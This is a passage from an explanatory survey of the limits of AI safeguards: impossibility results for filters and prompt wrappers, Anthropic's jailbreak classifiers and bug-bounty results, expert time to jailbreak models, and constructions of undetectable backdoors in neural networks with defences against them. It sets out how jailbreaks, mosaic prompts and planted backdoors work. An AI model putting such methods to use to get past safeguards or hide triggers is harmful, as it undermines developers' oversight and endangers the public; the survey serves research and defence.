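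In these terms, Ball and colleagues change both the creative model and the rule so that the model can send messages to the rule without the boring model detecting them. Villa and colleagues argue that this contradicts their completeness requirement, that the system should usually give acceptable results when nobody is attacking it. The objection applies only to the output theorem, because the input theorem does not change the definition of harm.

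Villa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, that if the creative and boring models are each complete and secure for their own part of the job, the combination is too. But this assumes the boring model is secure, and whether such a model can exist is disputed. They accept that a secure boring model may have to be about as complex as the creative model.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

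Other limits don't depend on a slow puzzle. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) consider training instead of filters. They prove that, within their framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

The framework treats the model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, and the prompt as evidence about which one is producing the text. Suppose the bad component starts with odds of one in a million, and the attacker can find sentences that are each twice as likely to come from it as from the good one. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, which makes the two components about equally likely. Thirty sentences make the bad component about a thousand times likelier than the good one. If further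 training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

In this framework, reducing a behaviour gives far less protection than removing it. But the theorem shows that the prompts exist, not that an attacker can find them with little effort. It also depends on the components staying distinguishable as the prompt gets longer, and real models may not behave like mixtures of such components. It does not cover a separate filter or a limit on prompt length.

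Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested training and filters together. As they gave filters more computing power, the rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero for every model they tried. This is weak evidence that the rate can never reach zero, because they identified harmful answers by keywords. If the keywords wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, the measured rate would stay near 2% even with a perfect filter.

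### Harmful results from harmless answers

Even a filter that judges every answer correctly can miss harm that arises only when the answers are combined. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov and co-authors, describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together. Ransomware, for instance, consists partly of functions that are harmless on their own. The attack works only if the task can be split this way and the user has the skill to assemble the pieces, so it helps experts more than beginners.

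More computing power does not solve this problem for a filter that judges each conversation separately. Glukhov and co-authors conclude that censoring a model's answers can't guarantee security without severely limiting the model's usefulness. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who may use a model and monitoring what each user does over time.

A single answer can also serve both good and bad purposes. Someone who asks how a coworker might try to upset them may want to protect themselves or to upset the coworker. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study this as a game between a defender and an attacker, where one's gain is the other's loss and an AI advises both without being able to tell which is asking. In almost every game of this kind, if the AI's advice always lets the defender work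 out her best strategy, it also always lets an attacker with at least as much computing ability work out his.

Advice shared with both attacker and defender sometimes doesn't help the defender. Suppose the two each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one chooses correctly, that player gets all of it; otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each expects half. The defender expects three-quarters if only she learns the location, and only half if both do. But Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the information gives the defender the full benefit without helping the attacker. A model that withholds some details may therefore do better than one that either answers fully or refuses.

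### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- continuity, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- utility preservation, meaning that safe prompts stay unchanged;
- completeness, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

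For example, prompts could be points on a line, where a prompt's position is its danger score and only scores below 5 are safe. The wrapper must then leave prompts at 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

The prompt that gets through is only borderline, so letting it through does little harm. A designer could have the wrapper start rewriting prompts at 4.8 instead and accept changes to a few safe ones. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that clearly unsafe prompts get through if danger rises steeply enough past the boundary compared with how quickly the wrapper can reduce it. They report such rises in two of the three language models they tested.

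A computer proof checker has confirmed the theorems, but it is doubtful whether they apply to real prompts. The proof needs a space of prompts with no gaps, whereas text consists of separate symbols, and adding the word "not" can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, but it shows only that a complete wrapper must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which matters little if one of them was a request for help building a bomb. They explicitly exclude output filters, blocklists and systems that reject prompts from their results. The trilemma does not apply to a filter that can refuse a suspicious prompt, because it doesn't have to find a similar safe one.

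## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: raising the attacker's cost

A filter may be worth having even if some prompts can always get past it, as long as those prompts are hard enough to find. Anthropic relies on this in its main defence against jailbreaks, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks on a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

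*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why universal jailbreaks matter most. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and usually couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose the project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, which is about what the best participant in Anthropic's first test achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps aren't independent, because a method that works on one question works on nearly all of them.

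### How the classifiers work

Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes questions and answers of each kind.
3. Language models translate and reword this material and disguise some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also write new attacks.
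4. Anthropic trains two classifiers, which are themselves language models, on the results and on a stock of harmless conversations.

The input classifier checks each prompt. After every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more training data.

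### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 people actively participated over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

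An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report depended on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. A real attacker could have exploited that fault just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

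The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the bounty showed only that a very strict filter is hard to bypass.

The bounty did give useful evidence about which layer does the work. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the participants' prompts and ran them against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. (Even the unguarded model's rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.)

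Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, reports a test in which 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the jailbreak prompts specifically targeted classifiers, but the list was fixed, so the test did not include attackers who adapt to the defense.

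The public challenge was a better test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, another had a borderline universal jailbreak and the other two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

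Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But real attackers have more than a week, and they don't report what they find.

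### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the older design judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Attacks that exploited this also made the model less competent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. This drop offers some protection, since an amateur would get worse advice without knowing which parts were wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's competence less.

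The team's solution was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more secure but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they had a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to an expensive one. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening.

A probe uses calculations that the model has already done. As Claude processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

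p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The theorem about weak filters does not cover such a probe.

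The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of their scores is too high. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
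|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 24% for the older design. It would refuse about 500 of every million ordinary requests, compared with 440,000 for the 2025 prototype.

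The gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have found about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The tester who found it took 30 hours, close to the average of 27 hours that testers reported per jailbreak for four universal jailbreaks of the older design.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Someone may still find one, because participants in the bounty for the version with two classifiers also found none, and experts outside the bounty later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

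### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models by arrangement with their developers. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, whose team does this work, adds that attacks have become much harder where developers have put in dedicated engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak:

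| What differs | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two models, six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer (two recent models) | 30 minutes | over ten times as long |
| Type of harm (same model) | 10 minutes for a non-biological harm | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

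The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is about fortyfold. A jailbreak that was already public worked on the earlier model, while the later model required a new one. One team compared only two unnamed models, so the result can't establish how fast safeguards in general are improving.

The other rows suggest that progress depends on how much a developer spends and on what. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. If spending makes the difference, the defender's disadvantage is temporary, at least for closed models and the harms their developers choose to guard against.

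Results from 2026 are just as uneven. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

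Anthropic had a more public dispute over Fable 5. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the US government forced the company to disable its two strongest models in June, three days after their launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor software flaws in the demonstration it reviewed, and that these were already known and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak.

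Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak that unlocked its hacking abilities. The government could still have found a narrower one, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Whether Fable 5 was "jailbroken" therefore depends on the kind of jailbreak, and a test that counts only universal ones may miss narrower ones that worry a government.

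In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but that jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use, so the companies with weaker safeguards don't need a research breakthrough to catch up.

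### What a jailbreak costs an attacker

Suppose a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour. A jailbreak that takes 10 minutes costs $25, and one that takes 7 hours costs about $1,000. The longest search for a universal jailbreak that Cunningham and colleagues report was against the exchange classifier. It took 100 hours, which would cost $15,000.

A cost of $1,000, or even $15,000, would stop few determined criminals. The bigger change is in who can carry out a jailbreak. The 10-minute jailbreak in the institute's test was already public, so anyone who could search the web might have used it. For the 7-hour one, an attacker would need to be an expert or hire one, and a hired expert might go to the police.

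A search that takes days also exposes the attacker. Testers of Anthropic's final system sent an average of about 114 prompts an hour. At that pace, an attacker would send more than 11,000 prompts in 100 hours, and many of them would set off the classifiers. Participants in a bounty can carry on, but an ordinary user would risk losing the account and having to start again under another name. Raising the time an attack takes from minutes to days therefore shuts out most amateurs and impulsive attackers, though it would probably not stop a government or a well-funded group.

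Sharing jailbreaks can undo much of this. If someone spends $15,000 on a jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand people pay nothing and need no skill. How long it keeps working therefore matters as much as what it cost to find. If Anthropic fixes the weakness within a week, somebody has to pay for another search, but if nobody notices for a year, the original cost hardly matters. This is a good reason to pay people to report jailbreaks. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks circulating on social media and public forums, if they reveal information related to biological threats. Such reports won't help against a group that keeps its jailbreak secret.

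Automation is the other threat. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning and jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on leading ones. If a program could do those 100 hours of work for $300 of computing time, the cost would fall by 98%, and if the program were easy to use, attackers would need little expertise.

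An automated attack may still need to send many prompts to the guarded model, unless most of the search can run on a copy or a similar open-weight model. The developer can run the same attack program before release, with no limit on queries, and fix what it finds, but this helps only if each fix blocks a whole class of attacks.

### Whether anyone can test a secret defence

Rando and colleagues object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complicated, proprietary defences. Anthropic's record partly supports this objection. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system, and Anthropic chose the questions, the graders and the definition of success for its own bounties. Participants learned how the system was organised but, unlike attackers in the CIFAR-10 contest, couldn't inspect the weights. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful reports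 in the first bounty mainly exploited the scoring rules, for example with very long answers that gained points through their length.

Secrecy also makes a defence hard to compare over time. A company can change its safeguards after a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and the published result then describes an earlier version of the system.

Still, outsiders can measure how much time and money it takes to attack the whole system without knowing how it works. FAR.AI's comparison tested four companies' models under identical conditions. But such tests can only set an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defence. Once an expert has found a jailbreak in seven hours, we know that it doesn't take a month, but 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak don't prove that the next 100 will fail as well, particularly if the next attacker has better tools. A developer could strengthen the evidence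 by giving trusted testers full access to the classifiers, as a cryptographer would want, and publishing how much time and money the testers used.

Another reply is that developers don't need to protect everything equally well. The UK AI Security Institute notes that harm may be easier to guard against in areas with few legitimate uses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a company can set its classifiers to block doubtful cases without annoying many customers. Narrowing the subject also partly solves the problem of defining harm, because staff can list what counts as harmful.

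This reply is convincing for biological and chemical weapons, and the institute's comparison of 5 hours with 10 minutes supports it. Even there, the safeguards hinder some legitimate users. In the 2025 tests, refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and the 2026 probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Malicious hacking requests are much harder to separate from legitimate ones, because a company looking for flaws in its own software asks for the same help as a criminal looking for a way in. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

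A strong defence on one model also gives the public limited protection, because an attacker can choose another model. In the FAR.AI test, anyone refused by Fable 5 could have turned to a model that was jailbroken for under $300. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because their users can switch the classifiers off. The institute estimated in its report that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, even perfect classifiers on every closed model would delay an attacker by less than a year, though governments and companies could use that time to prepare.

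## Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, searching the finished model won't help a buyer find anything the seller hid in it. This is true even though the buyer, unlike a defender against jailbreaks, can take its time.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications it withheld from the firm. But the firm may have planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application with a few details secretly altered in a particular way, and it could sell those alterations to applicants. Past applications almost never contain them, so the accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

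### What "undetectable" means

Earlier researchers often called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it, which left open whether the next detector would find it. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this with a definition based on a game:

1. The client specifies a training method, and a referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model by that method. On tails, the referee uses the malicious trainer's method, which also produces a secret key.
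2. The referee gives the model to a tester, who knows both methods but not the key.
3. The tester guesses which method produced the model.

Random guessing is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better. In symbols, for every efficient tester T,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and T is a tester that outputs 1 to flag a model as backdoored. The number n sets the level of security, like the length of a key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the condition holds for testers with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers that can see all the weights.

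The backdoor must also let anyone with the key turn an input into a very similar one that the model labels differently.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The first construction works with any model. It uses digital signatures, which involve two keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the private key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. The trainer proceeds as follows:

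1. Train an ordinary model and generate a pair of keys.
2. Choose some bits of the input, where small changes will go unnoticed, to hold a signature. Choose one more bit to hold the desired answer.
3. Add a procedure to the model that uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for the rest of the input.
4. If it is valid, output the desired answer. Otherwise, output the ordinary model's answer.

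To use the backdoor, the trainer sets the answer bit, signs the input with the private key and writes the signature into the chosen bits. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so the trainer could hide the signature and the answer bit in the lowest bits of 513 of them. Each of those values would change by at most one level out of 255. Under the CIFAR-10 rules, an attacker can change every value by eight.

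A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and the original. Forging one is infeasible if one-way functions exist, so under that assumption the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The existence of one-way functions is the safest of the assumptions behind hardness results in AI security. Applicants who buy altered inputs can't work out how to alter others, so the firm remains the only source of new ones.

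A tester who reads the weights may well recognise the signature check. The tester still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, but could run the same check on every incoming application and reject any with a valid signature.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Every input the client has fails the signature check, so the weights that perform the check usually have zero gradient, and training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent by taking a majority vote of three copies of it. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. A client who saw that training changed nothing would have reason to be suspicious.

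The construction also limits what anyone can learn by testing a model for adversarial examples. Even if a training method guaranteed models with no adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could produce a model in which every input has one, and a black-box tester couldn't tell the two apart. According to lecture notes from MIT, a cryptographic backdoor works on every input rather than almost every one, and it needs far fewer changes to a long input than the roughly √n that concentration of measure predicts for random strings of n bits.

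### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction fools even a tester who sees every weight. Its drawback, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes of this research, is a focus on relatively simple models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer of "random Fourier features". Each unit in that layer has a list of random weights g and a random offset b, and for an input x it calculates

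cos(2π(g · x + b))

Training never changes g or b. It only adjusts how the network adds up the units' outputs, and the sign of the total determines the label.

A malicious trainer picks a secret pattern k and draws each unit's weights g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the sign of the unit's output, for example from 0.81 to −0.81. Since this happens in every unit, the total changes sign and the label flips.

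The tampered weights fall into narrow bands along the direction of k instead of following a smooth bell curve. Finding those bands without knowing the direction is as hard as certain lattice problems closely related to learning with errors, even for a tester who can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers. These problems concern arbitrary lattices, so Anthropic's quantum attack on lattices with special structure doesn't apply. The rest of the training proceeds normally, so someone who had corrupted only the random number generator could plant the backdoor without the firm's knowledge.

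Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption. They leave open whether either backdoor can survive further training of the random weights. The Fourier version is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get k by subtracting one from the other.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later reported a more serious weakness: someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Although the backdoor is well hidden, it therefore gives its owner no special power.

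### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove in the same paper, from July 2026, that a trainer can have both secrecy and exclusive power in some deep networks. The network must meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, which reduces them to a much smaller number m. Training never changes this matrix.
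- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so similar values lead to similar outputs and different values to different outputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer picks a secret pattern z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of the matrix A at random, on condition that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. For any input x,

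A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive almost the same values for x + z as for x, so the network gives almost the same output for both.

The tampering is hard to detect because untampered matrices have such patterns too. There are 2^n possible patterns, and a random matrix almost certainly maps some of them very close to zero. The trainer's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with more of these patterns than usual, but nearly all matrices have about the same number, so the bias is barely detectable.

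The theorem uses total variation distance to measure how detectable the tampering is. This distance is the most that any test's chance of raising an alarm can differ between honest and tampered models. Ignoring smaller factors, it is about √(m/n), and the trainer's advantage over everyone else is about 2^(n/m). The advantage compares how close together the trainer can bring the outputs for two different inputs with how close anyone else can bring them.

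Suppose the first layer reduces a million values to 100, so n/m is 10,000. The detectable difference is then about 1%, so in the coin-toss game even a tester with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 50.5% of the time. The trainer's advantage would be about 2^10,000. A buyer could combine weak evidence from many models by the same trainer, but by the same rough calculation would need about 10,000 separately trained models.

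The backdoor's secrecy doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, but the trainer's exclusive use of it does, because anyone with enough time could try all 2^n patterns. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain lattice problems in the worst case, and they show that finding another pattern nearly as good would then be infeasible. If that assumption were false, users could find such patterns too, but they would also find them in honest networks, so finding one would not reveal who had tampered.

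In small experiments, the trainer's advantage was larger than the theorem guarantees. With 100 inputs reduced to 10 values, the secret pattern produced a result of length 1.6 × 10^−10. The best of three other algorithms reached 0.03, about 200 million times as large. The theorem's main factor here is 2^10, or about 1,000. The larger advantage weakens the secrecy, because a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the matrices apart. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient tester could, but they haven't proved it.

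They also built a network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, to show that the constraints allow useful models. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using those numbers identified about 89% of the garments, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network's first layer reduces 784 values to 256, so n/m is about 3 and √(m/n) is about 0.57. At that size the theorem guarantees very little secrecy, and the team left a precise estimate for later work.

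### What this backdoor does, and whether language models fit

While the loan backdoor makes two nearly identical inputs receive different labels, this one makes two different inputs look alike to the network. A trainer could use it to create false matches or hide real differences in a system that compares records or images.

That power is narrow because the two inputs always differ by the secret pattern, so the trainer can't make two arbitrary pictures match. On a photograph, adding z changes each pixel value by one level, which a good image classifier ought to ignore anyway. (For the clothing pictures, the team enlarged the pattern to make the change more visible.) The backdoor would be more harmful in a system that is meant to notice small changes, such as one that checks whether someone has edited a set of accounts. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer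 reveals z to prove that it trained a model.

Today's language models meet only the third constraint, because text consists of separate tokens. Their first layer is a table that assigns each token a list of numbers. Training normally adjusts these numbers rather than leaving them random. Even a frozen random table would be a poor fit, because with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, n/m is about 31, which gives a detectable difference of about 18%. Also, adding z to the code for one token doesn't give the code for another.

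The second constraint is a larger obstacle. A language model often has to give much the same answer to very different prompts, which the constraint forbids. Even an ordinary classifier with ten classes would probably violate it, because reducing many values to ten loses information, so the team built a network without that final step. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to current language models, but this isn't evidence that they are free of backdoors. Two other attacks from May 2026 target more practical image classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that the attacks' secrecy depends on computational assumptions or experiments.

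### Obfuscated models and transformers

Another way to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is to make the weights unintelligible. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for scrambling a program without changing what it does. If two programs of similar size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

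This guarantee doesn't quite cover a backdoored model, which behaves differently from the original on a few inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had therefore doubted that obfuscation alone would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem by also assuming that one-way functions exist. They convert a trained network into a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. They prove that the trainer can then plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and that others can't copy.

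Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored model with one from an honest trainer who also scrambles the finished model. A firm might scramble its model to protect trade secrets or training data, but a client could refuse to accept it. The method is also far too slow for practical use, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. For language models, they hide the trigger in the wording of a prompt, much as a harmful request is hidden in the proof about weak filters.

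In 2024, Andis Draguns and co-authors built a backdoor more directly, by writing cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues know of no proof that this backdoor is undetectable.

So far, a proof of secrecy from someone who sees the weights has required either a special type of network or an honest trainer who does something unusual:

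| Where the trainer hides the backdoor | Models covered | What the tester may see | What secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added signature check | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| The random hidden layer | One hidden layer of random features | All weights | Hard lattice problems |
| The random first layer | Deep networks that meet three constraints | All weights | Nothing unproved |
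| A scrambled network | Any that the honest trainer would also scramble | All weights | Obfuscation and one-way functions |

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, building on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, a user can pick a random number such as 57 and use the program to compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then has the program add 77 and 73, which gives 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85^3), so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result,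 even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach works for a model if the quantity it predicts follows a simple enough rule. Suppose a model predicts prices, and true prices are a linear function of the inputs. To check the price for a suspicious input, the client picks two random points on a straight line through that input. If the model predicts 13 one step away and 16 two steps away, the price at the suspicious input should be 10, whatever the model outputs there. The client repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

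The attacker can't corrupt many inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, which the client can measure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the random points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input and is therefore probably uncorrupted. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it tests only points near the suspicious input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

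The method needs no access to the weights and no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values. But it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. For a model with 1,000 input values, guaranteeing a price within $1 requires the model to be within a two-hundredth of a cent on most inputs. The magnification is much worse if the true rule is a polynomial instead of a straight line. For a cubic rule with 1,000 inputs, the proved bound on the magnification is on the order of 700 billion, ignoring constants.

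For some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees, the client can produce a complete clean model. The client uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates from fresh data how much each one matters. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same clean model, so the attacker's choice of model doesn't affect the result. For some of these rules, this method takes far less computing time than any known way to train a model from scratch.

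The theorems are unusually strong because they assume nothing about the supplied model except that it is accurate. Their weakness is that they also assume the task follows simple rules, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or predicting text follows rules that simple. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

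### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could also ignore the question of whether a model has a backdoor and ask only whether the current input is setting one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs the model will receive and an original model.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
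3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make it impossible to tell which model was the original and which was altered.

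With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of possible models is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender can succeed almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The winning strategy is to train new models on the suspect model's outputs. If ε is one in a million, a batch of 200,000 random inputs has less than a 20% chance of including any altered ones. The defender trains a model on each of many such batches and raises an alarm if most of these models give a different output from the suspect model on the current input. For a class with VC dimension 1,000, the proof implies that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

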